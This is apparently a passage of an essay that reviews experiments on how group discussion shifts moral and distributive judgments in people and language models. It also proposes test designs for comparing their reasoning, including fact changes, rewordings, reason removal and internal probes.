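*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments of this kind with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed rules for distributing income and chose one. In most of the experiments, members then drew their income class at random and received real money in proportion to it. Nobody knew in advance whether they would be rich or poor.

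The researchers wanted to settle whether people in that position would choose maximin, as the philosopher John Rawls had argued, or the highest average utility, as the economist John Harsanyi had argued. (With a fixed number of people, the highest average is also the highest total.) Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three-quarters chose neither, preferring to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum income. Ten chose the highest average without this floor, and one chose maximin. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had already found the same strong preference for a floor in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*.

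Participants also ranked the rules privately at several points, which makes it possible to see how the discussion affected their rankings. The table shows the share of participants who ranked each rule first.

| Rule | At the start | Just before discussion | After discussion and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Highest average above a floor | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Highest average with a limited gap between rich and poor | 13% | 10% | 7% |
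| Highest minimum (maximin) | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Between the first two rankings, participants read about the rules, took a test on them and, in most of the experiments, made practice choices for money. Support for the highest average rose while they worked alone, then fell back once they talked (last column). If discussion generally made people favour the total, that support should have risen after they talked. Instead, people moved towards a rule that takes both the average and the poorest into account. They didn't simply become more concerned about the poorest, because support for maximin fell too.

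People might also have ranked the floor rule first because their group had just adopted it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found some evidence against this in experiments where they imposed a floor without any discussion. The number of participants who ranked the floor rule first was 25 out of 50 both before and after. This control is imperfect, since people may feel more committed to a rule they voted for than to one imposed on them.

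As in Munich, some people also agreed to a group verdict that they did not fully share. Of the experiments that ended in a choice, 76 required the group to be unanimous, yet in 74% of these, at least one member privately preferred a different rule.

In the recorded discussions, participants worried that people would starve or turn to crime without an income floor, and that too high a floor would discourage work. One group did choose the highest average income after a member argued for judging as "some kind of god" looking down on society, though another member hoped not to end up at the bottom.

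The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about morality is that someone with no concern for the poor could still choose an income floor. Any participant might have drawn the lowest income, so the floor also served as insurance. One participant liked it because "you're not going to walk away empty".

### People dividing money for others

Insurance can't explain how people divide money among others. In *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) had 322 people choose between equal, total-maximising and maximin allocations for other people. Some then thought about similar decisions alone, while others discussed them in pairs. Discussion shifted choices by focusing attention on whoever would get the least.

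The people who reflected alone, a comparison that the Munich experiments lacked, help to rule out extra thinking time as the cause.

Ueshima and Kameda's *Group Discussion Clarifies the Difference between Maximin and Equality Principles* reports two earlier experiments in which people became less averse to inequality after a group discussion and preferred the maximin allocation. In the example above, that is a move from D to C. Someone who chooses equal shares out of sympathy for the poorest person may not have noticed that the poorest person would get more under C, and a partner can point this out. On a 2019 poster, Ueshima reports that discussion convinced some people who had been choosing equality as a rule of thumb to change their minds, and that the change was long-lasting.

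In the first Munich experiment, by contrast, the shift disappeared in private. The difference may lie in the arguments available. "The poorest person gets 5 here and only 4 there" is easy to check and still true afterwards, whereas no comparable fact shows whether saving five lives justifies pushing a man off a bridge.

But discussion can also make people more egalitarian, as Ferreira and colleagues found in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*. They had groups discuss distributional choices in writing for ten minutes, and this shifted members toward equality more than deliberating alone did. Among participants who stood to lose money from equality, the shift seemed to come largely from starting to identify with the group. Persuasion and comparison with others seemed to matter more for participants whose own payoff was unaffected. These participants are closer to people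 judging a trolley case, who have nothing to gain or lose.

The two sets of findings may differ because people were offered different options. If the equal division is also the one that gives the poorest person the most, people who care about the poorest will look like egalitarians. They will look less egalitarian only when equality would leave the poorest worse off. Discussion did not lead people in either case towards the largest total regardless of who received it.

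### Models dividing resources

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the divisions that several models propose meet standard definitions of fairness, including equitability (everyone values their own share equally), envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and maximin (the worst-off person gets as much as possible). The models' choices did not match people's preferences. Money can also reduce inequality. When two heirs want the same house, for example, one can take it and pay the other. The models did not make good use of such payments.

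Some of the models did very differently when they chose from a menu of divisions instead of proposing their own. The people in these experiments mostly chose from a menu, so a model might look less fair than they did only because it had to work out the division itself. The same problem would arise in a group experiment if single copies of a model picked from a list while groups negotiated freely.

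*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people allocate scarce resources. Models can appear to agree with people in clear cases and still differ sharply from them in contested ones. Even if the average rate of agreement is high, models and people could therefore differ greatly in the cases a committee would need to discuss.

Both findings are about models choosing individually, so they don't show whether copies of a model that discuss how to divide resources would move towards maximizing the total, helping the worst-off person or sharing equally.

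### How far the boost extends

In people, the boost extends to everyday rule-breaking, but it doesn't seem to reflect a general preference for larger totals. When people discuss how to divide money, they pay more attention to whoever gets the least, or settle on a rule that protects that person before maximising the average.

These results are less contradictory than they look. In the footbridge case, the worst-off person dies whatever the bystander does, so maximin alone can't decide between pushing and refusing. A judge could then compare what happens to the second worst-off person, who lives if the bystander pushes and dies otherwise. Someone who compares outcomes this way, from the worst-off person up, will approve of the push without adding up lives. Paying more attention to how badly each person fares could therefore make groups more willing both to accept a sacrifice and to guarantee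 everyone a minimum. This would fit the finding that groups are more sensitive to consequences, although no experiment has yet measured both kinds of judgment in the same groups.

The evidence for models is more limited. Their boost isn't confined to killing either, as the historical dilemmas showed, but in everyday disputes the direction in which they moved depended on their partner and on who spoke first. A shift found in one kind of discussion may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same model. An allocation task with options like A to D would directly test whether discussion makes copies care more about total welfare or only makes them more tolerant of harming people. If they care more about total welfare, they should move towards A or B, whereas greater tolerance of harm would give them no particular reason to move.

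## Same verdict, same reasoning? How to test it

People and models could both become more accepting of a sacrifice when they judge it in groups, but for different reasons. The same problem arises when they judge alone, and researchers have studied that case for longer.

In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* The 464 short scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. The researchers also tested whether the model had memorised the scenarios.

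They also warned against reading too much into the result, which they called an anecdote. Moral judgments of such scenarios depend heavily on features that are easy to spot in a text, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 matched people's judgments less well where intuitions conflict. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

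In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 of these scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical each act was, from −4 to 4. Each person saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
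|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| A politician spending taxes on an extension to his home | To his city | −3.09 → −0.01 | −3.88 → −3.63 |
| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours | Two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

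Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur's result was only slightly closer to people's than Llama 3.1's, even though Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

### Why a high correlation proves little

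On the original scenarios, the four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. Correlations this high are easy to get because people's published average ratings were clearly good (2.4 or higher) for 16 of the 30 acts and clearly bad (−1.96 or lower) for the other 14. A rater who gave all the good acts one positive score and all the bad acts one negative score would also correlate with people at 0.99. So these correlations show almost nothing beyond the models' ability to sort good acts from bad ones.

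On the reworded scenarios, the correlations dropped to between 0.46 and 0.64. Someone who ignored the changes and gave each reworded act the human rating of the original would get a correlation of 0.54. GPT-3.5 (0.46) and GPT-4o-mini (0.53) did no better, and Centaur (0.61) and Llama (0.64) did only slightly better.

Familiar scenarios can't distinguish reasoning from recall because both lead to the same answer. A model might infer that innocent people are in prison and that freeing them would end an injustice. Or it might have learned from its training text that campaigns to release prisoners usually get praise. Checking for memorised scenarios doesn't rule out this second explanation, because the exact sentence needn't have been in the training text. Describing the prisoners as "rightfully" imprisoned does distinguish the two, because it removes the injustice but keeps nearly all the familiar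 wording.

Some of the rewordings are very odd, though, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. A model may treat a word like "mosquito" as a mistake and rate the scenario the writer seems to have meant, even though the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models match people better on scenarios that people find clear, so confusing items probably explain some of the gap. They don't explain the gap on the scenarios about the prisoners or the politician's taxes, which are easy to understand. The four models are also old, and newer ones may well detect the changes.

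Correlation also ignores how far apart two sets of ratings are. If one judge's ratings are always a point higher than another's, the correlation is still perfect. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, but there were clear gaps between them in 52 of the situations. A utilitarian boost of around half a point could easily be smaller than gaps like these.

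### Changing the facts one at a time

If two judges reason alike, changing a fact in a dilemma should shift their approval by about the same amount. Researchers can measure this shift by subtracting the approval rate when a feature is absent from the rate when it is present. If 65% of people approve of a harm that is a side effect and 50% approve of one that is a means to the goal, being a side effect has a weight of 15 percentage points.

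Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, did this with 62 moral stories from four earlier papers, each of which 25 people had answered with a yes or no. They compared five features:

- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether someone uses personal force
- whether the victim would have suffered the harm anyway
- whether the person acting also benefits
- whether the act targets the source of the danger or its potential victims

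Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's aversion to personal force, and no model clearly shared people's general preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means. So those two models could agree with people about the footbridge case while sharing only part of their reasoning. Pushing the stranger involves personal force and uses him as a means. Dropping him through a trap door with a switch removes the personal force but still uses him as a means. A model averse only to personal force should approve of the trap door about as readily as it approves of diverting the trolley, whereas people approve of the trap door less readily.

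The same researchers used software to search for a prompt that would bring an older GPT-3.5 model's verdicts closer to people's. The resulting prompt, "James is a consequentialist," raised agreement from 32% to 40%. Few people are consequentialists, as the Oxford scale showed, so the prompt probably didn't make the model reason more like people.

The weakness of this experiment is that the stories differ in more than the five features. If most stories with personal force also use the victim as a means, the weights of those two features are hard to separate. The number of stories also limits precision. Suppose approval varies between stories with a standard deviation of 25 points, and half the stories have a given feature. The margin of error on that feature's weight is then about 12 points either way, so a weight of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

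A computer can avoid both problems by combining features at random in thousands of cases. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. People spare the larger group about 80% of the time and the smaller group about 20%, a difference of 60 percentage points. The difference was over 90 points for the GPT-4 family and close to 100 for o1-mini. Both people and these models favor the larger group, so they would give the same verdict in most cases where only the numbers differ. But they would give different verdicts when numbers have to be weighed against something else, such as when the larger group is crossing illegally.

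Another way to compare weights is to repeat whole psychology experiments with models. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.96 in a study of deception but at only 0.58 in a study of consent. High agreement on one moral topic doesn't reliably predict agreement on another.

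Even when models showed the same effect as people, they often exaggerated it. In one story, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effect on the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of people said he caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini gave that answer in every run of the harmful version and in no run of the helpful one.

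The study of rule-breaking comes closest to testing the reasoning itself. People are more likely to say that someone broke a rule if the act defeated the rule's purpose, especially if the purpose was morally good. Whether the purpose was good no longer made a significant difference once the researchers adjusted for how bad each person thought the act was. This suggests that people's disapproval of the act influences how they read the rule. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, but whether the purpose was good still mattered to its ratings after the same adjustment. Only Gemini Pro showed the same pattern as people, and its ratings correlated with theirs at just 0.62. A model can therefore match people's verdicts closely without matching the structure behind them, and vice versa. However, the human sample was only 127 students, so the effect may have disappeared in people partly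 because the study was too small to detect what remained of it.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) directly studied the step between reading a story and reaching a verdict. In the story, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales, as two groups of people had done.

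The models' average character ratings for the four choices correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in one of the two comparisons. The motives were another matter:

| Change when the doctor reports the fraud | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Better character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

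People thought better of a doctor who spoke up, but they also suspected more malice and did not think the doctor had a stronger wish to help. Every model did infer a stronger wish to help. This difference could matter a great deal if group discussion makes judges more sympathetic to the person who has to choose, because the models start with a much kinder view of people's motives.

In all these comparisons, a difference in weights is good evidence that two judges reason differently. Equal weights are weaker evidence that they reason alike, because weights, like the parameters of the CNI model, describe how answers vary with the facts, and different steps can produce the same pattern.

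### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

A judge who reasons from the facts should give the same answer when only the wording changes. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested whether GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 do this. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

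In the first study, the models and 285 people answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models favoured inaction in the dilemmas more strongly than people did, whether or not acting broke a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both tendencies appeared again in a second study with 474 new participants and matched wordings, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

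In the Reddit study, the researchers asked both whether to do something and whether to refrain. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. Suppose a model is evenly divided about an act but has a 30-point bias towards "no". It will say yes 35% of the time to either question, so its support for the act will appear to be 35% or 65%, depending on which one it is asked. That 30-point difference is much larger than the pooled boost in personal dilemmas.

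In the fourth study, the biases were strong in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but absent from the same model before its chatbot training and from Centaur. So at least in Llama, chatbot training seems to have introduced them. If that is right, groups of chatbots and groups of people may start with different kinds of reluctance to act, and a discussion that reduces the chatbots' reluctance could look like a utilitarian boost.

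Even a trivial change of labels can alter models' verdicts, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold up. The self-driving car experiment used "Case 1" and "Case 2", so the objection applies to it. But a preference for one label probably can't explain why GPT-4 gave so much weight to the number of people spared. The larger group appears under each label about equally often, so a model that always chose Case 1 would spare that group only about half the time.

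A model's answers can shift even when the prompt stays the same. When Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the same trolley prompt twice, nine days apart, the share of utilitarian answers fell from 30% to 14%. Researchers who run all their solo trials one week and all their group trials the next could mistake such a shift for the effect of discussion.

The hard part of this test is deciding which changes in wording should make no difference. When asked whether someone would be in the wrong, a judge can coherently answer "no" both for doing something and for not doing it, since both may be permissible. A lenient judge would then seem biased towards "no". Automatic checks of meaning may also miss morally important differences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a check in which a language program scored how similar reworded dilemmas were to the originals. The scores averaged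 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. But two dilemmas that differed only in whether a prisoner was "wrongfully convicted" or "rightfully convicted" would probably also score as very similar.

A test also needs enough pairs to detect inconsistency. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares five recent models' instant answers with their answers after reasoning, includes ten scenarios, each in two equivalent wordings. A model that generally changes its verdict on 26% of such pairs would still have about a 5% chance of giving matching verdicts on all ten.

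Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model reasons well, since a model that disapproved of everything would be perfectly consistent. The test is therefore most useful alongside the previous one, because a sound judge should change its answer when the facts change and keep it when they don't.

### Taking away a stated reason

Neither of those tests requires a justification. Researchers can check whether a stated justification is faithful by removing the reason a judge gave and seeing whether the verdict changes. If a model's stated reason for supporting the campaign is that the prisoners are innocent, it should stop supporting the campaign when they are guilty. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell by only 0.05 points when they were guilty. Schröder and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so they ran only half of this test, but any justification that relied on the prisoners' innocence would have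 been unfaithful.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) sets out a good design for the other half, again with a doctor who may report a colleague. Each story appears as originally written, with an added sentence stating the doctor's motive, or with one saying that the doctor acted on a Tuesday afternoon. The motives include professional duty, protecting patients, career ambition and a wish to harm the colleague. Another version states that the doctor did not have this last motive. The Tuesday sentence is a clever control because it shows how much an answer changes just because the story is longer.

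The same method would work on the discussion about the two children, where the copies' later turns appealed to personal growth after trauma. One could add a sentence to the story saying that the surviving child never recovers, then ask for new ratings. If the copies still gave a 6, their verdict did not depend on whether the child could grow. One could also test whether the argument about growth affects the verdict, by keeping the story unchanged and deleting every mention of growth from the transcript before asking for the private ratings.

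Researchers who study faithfulness also do the reverse. They add something to the prompt that should carry no weight, such as a remark that an expert prefers one answer. If the answer changes and the explanation leaves out the remark, the explanation is unfaithful. In a group, the addition could be an invented rating from another copy. In Erisken and colleagues' experiment, copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite hardly ever cited peer pressure, unlike copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Invented ratings would show whether peers' ratings have little effect on Gemini's ratings or change them without appearing in its explanations.

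A verdict that stays the same when a reason is removed is harder to interpret than one that changes. Someone may refuse to push the stranger because it would kill him and because it would use him as a means. Either reason might be enough, in which case removing one wouldn't change the verdict, even though both were sincere. Ratings help because they can fall without crossing from acceptable to unacceptable, but removing reasons in combination helps more.

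A changed verdict isn't conclusive either. Suppose a copy writes an argument before giving its rating, and researchers replace that argument with an opposite one. If the rating changes to match, the written argument has some influence. But the new argument may have persuaded the copy, so the change doesn't show that the copy's own argument produced the original rating.

### Looking inside the model

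Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in the calculations behind its answer. The model turns the text of a dilemma into long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read from these numbers whether, for example, the harm in the story is a means or a side effect. They can then alter the numbers to make the model treat one kind of harm as the other, and check whether its rating changes.

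The second step is essential because a model can hold information without using it. Nie and colleagues' results illustrate this in models' answers. Given a few examples, GPT-3.5 correctly identified which features a moral story contained 71% of the time, yet no model in the study clearly weighed harm as a means more heavily than harm as a side effect. Like that score, a successful probe would show that a model holds the information, but not that the information affects its judgments.

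Researchers could measure the numbers inside a model that are linked with disgust, the count of lives and agreement between speakers, first when a copy works alone and then at the end of a group discussion. If reducing the signal for agreement removed the boost and reducing the signal for lives didn't, that would show the cause much more clearly than any transcript could. The test requires access to a model's internal numbers, which is possible for five of the six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested because those five have openly available weights.

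A probe finds only what its designers thought to look for, and altering one signal may disturb others. Researchers also can't run the same test on people. Brain scans like Greene's show which areas are active, but nobody can reduce a person's concern for numbers without changing anything else. Looking inside a model can therefore show what affects its ratings, but a comparison with people has to rely on the other tests.

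### Grading reasons as well as verdicts

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and warn that existing evaluations of models' moral abilities focus mainly on whether models' verdicts match human judgments of carefully curated scenarios. In such scenarios, the trolley problem for example, the writer has already picked out what matters, so a judge has little to discover.

One alternative is to grade the reasoning against a list of points that a good answer should cover, as in the benchmark that Zhu and Lazar re-examined. An answer then gets credit for including the point that a child would have died anyway, even if experts disagree about the verdict. But an answer can also score well by listing every point without weighing any of them, so the grade can miss the difference between competence and imitation, which lies in how the judge uses a point after raising it.

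The story about the foreign volunteer with a contagious virus shows how to grade a judge's reasoning. A judge could get credit for mentioning that the virus might spread, and more credit only if the rating depends on whether the virus is deadly or causes stomach cramps. Another version could leave out how dangerous the virus is. A competent judge would ask, or say that the answer depends on it, whereas an imitator would probably write a confident essay anyway. The graders could also mix the important facts in with irrelevant ones, as happens in real cases.

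Graders have to be careful about style. In an earlier study, people rated GPT-4's answers to moral questions as more rational and trustworthy than university students' answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that preference to how the answers were written. Rewriting all the answers in the same plain style before grading would reduce the problem, as would grading each point separately instead of asking for an overall impression.

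### People also explain themselves afterwards

People often can't give faithful reasons for their judgments, so it may seem unfair to demand them from models. Almeida and colleagues point out that people are overconfident about how well they can explain things and have little access to some of their own mental processes. Cushman and Hauser's experiments show the same for moral judgment, since people followed a principle they didn't mention. Some people keep condemning an act when they can't defend their view, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. *Just wrong?* reports people's initial and revised judgments in several samples outside the West. In one, 69% of 181 people judged the act in a trolley case wrong at first, and 68% did so in their revised judgments.

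Those two percentages don't show that anyone invented their reasons, because people with good reasons also keep their views. But the objection is right that an unfaithful justification doesn't set a model apart from people, who also often give tidy reasons for verdicts they reached some other way.

People and models can still be compared despite this objection. Changing the facts, changing the wording and removing a stated reason are tests that work on both, and none requires people to explain themselves accurately. The sensible standard is how much two people, or two groups, differ on the same test. If removing a stated reason changes the verdicts of 60% of people and 55% of copies, the copies' reasons are about as faithful as people's. Whether either group reasons well is a separate question, which may matter more to a hospital committee.

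### One study for groups of people and groups of models

None of these tests has yet compared human and model groups under the same conditions. The Munich experiments and the model experiments differed in the stories, the discussion format and the task in the solo condition. A single study could remove most of these differences.

The stories should be new, so that no model has been trained on them, and people in a pilot study should find them clear. Each story would have the four versions the CNI model requires, plus a rewording that keeps the facts the same. Participants would rate how acceptable it is to act and, separately, how acceptable it is to refuse. Some stories should involve no moral choice, as in the experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues, to show whether ratings tend to rise in general.

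Everyone would communicate by typing, and people and models would receive the same instructions. The study would have four stages:

1. Each participant privately rates a story and names the main reason for the rating.
2. Participants are assigned at random to one of three conditions. Some discuss the story in threes for six rounds. Others work alone and write six entries. The rest read another group's discussion without contributing.
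3. Each participant writes a three-sentence note. A day later, people rate the story again with only their first answer and their note in front of them. The copies get the same two texts and no transcript.
4. Each participant rates a version of the story without the main reason they gave.

The note in stage 3 deals with a problem in the existing experiments, where people had to rely on memory but copies could reread everything. The solution is imperfect because people will remember more than they wrote. A second private rating, made by both people and copies with the whole transcript on view, would show how much that matters.

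Half of the discussion groups should have to agree on a rating, and the other half should be free to disagree. Each human group would also have a matching model group whose members start from the same ratings, so that both groups' ratings can move equally far up or down the scale. If three people begin at 2, 3 and 5, the researchers would choose three copies of the model that gave a 2, a 3 and a 5. Some models' ratings may vary too little for this, and for those the researchers would have to match the groups' average ratings instead.

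The ratings of acting and refusing would show what had changed:

| What changes in the group | Sacrifice with a large benefit | Sacrifice with a trivial benefit | Refusing when the benefit is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes count for more | more acceptable | less acceptable | less acceptable |
| The rule against harm counts for less | more acceptable | more acceptable | less acceptable |
| Judges become more lenient | more acceptable | more acceptable | more acceptable |

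The three conditions and the later private ratings would help to show why:

| Cause | Working alone for as long | Only reading a discussion | Private rating a day later | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reflection | same shift | some shift | shift remains | same as when alone |
| Persuasion by arguments | little or no shift | same shift | shift remains | towards the stronger arguments |
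| Going along with the group | no shift | little or no shift | shift disappears | towards the initial majority |
| Sharing responsibility | no shift | no shift | shift disappears | towards the sacrifice, whatever the majority |

If the human groups fit "outcomes count for more" and "persuasion", while the model groups fit "more lenient" and "going along", the matching verdicts would have come from different reasoning. If both fit the same rows, stage 4 is a further check. People and copies who say the number of lives moved them should both lower their ratings when fewer lives are at stake. Several causes may operate at once, so the researchers should state in advance how large each difference would have to be to count.

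The study would need to be much larger than the ones in Munich. If the average shift is a quarter of a point, as it was there, and shifts vary between groups with a standard deviation of half a point, each condition would need about 63 groups to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two conditions. Each Munich experiment had 15 or 16 groups per condition. With three people per group, the discussion condition alone would need 189 people, before splitting the groups by whether they have to agree.

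Running the models more times is inexpensive, but it can't make up for using too few stories. Researchers should run the trials for different conditions in mixed order over the same days, in case a model changes partway through. They should also report each group's results separately, because the averages reported so far don't show whether human groups differ from one another as much as Qwen2.5 differs from Qwen3.
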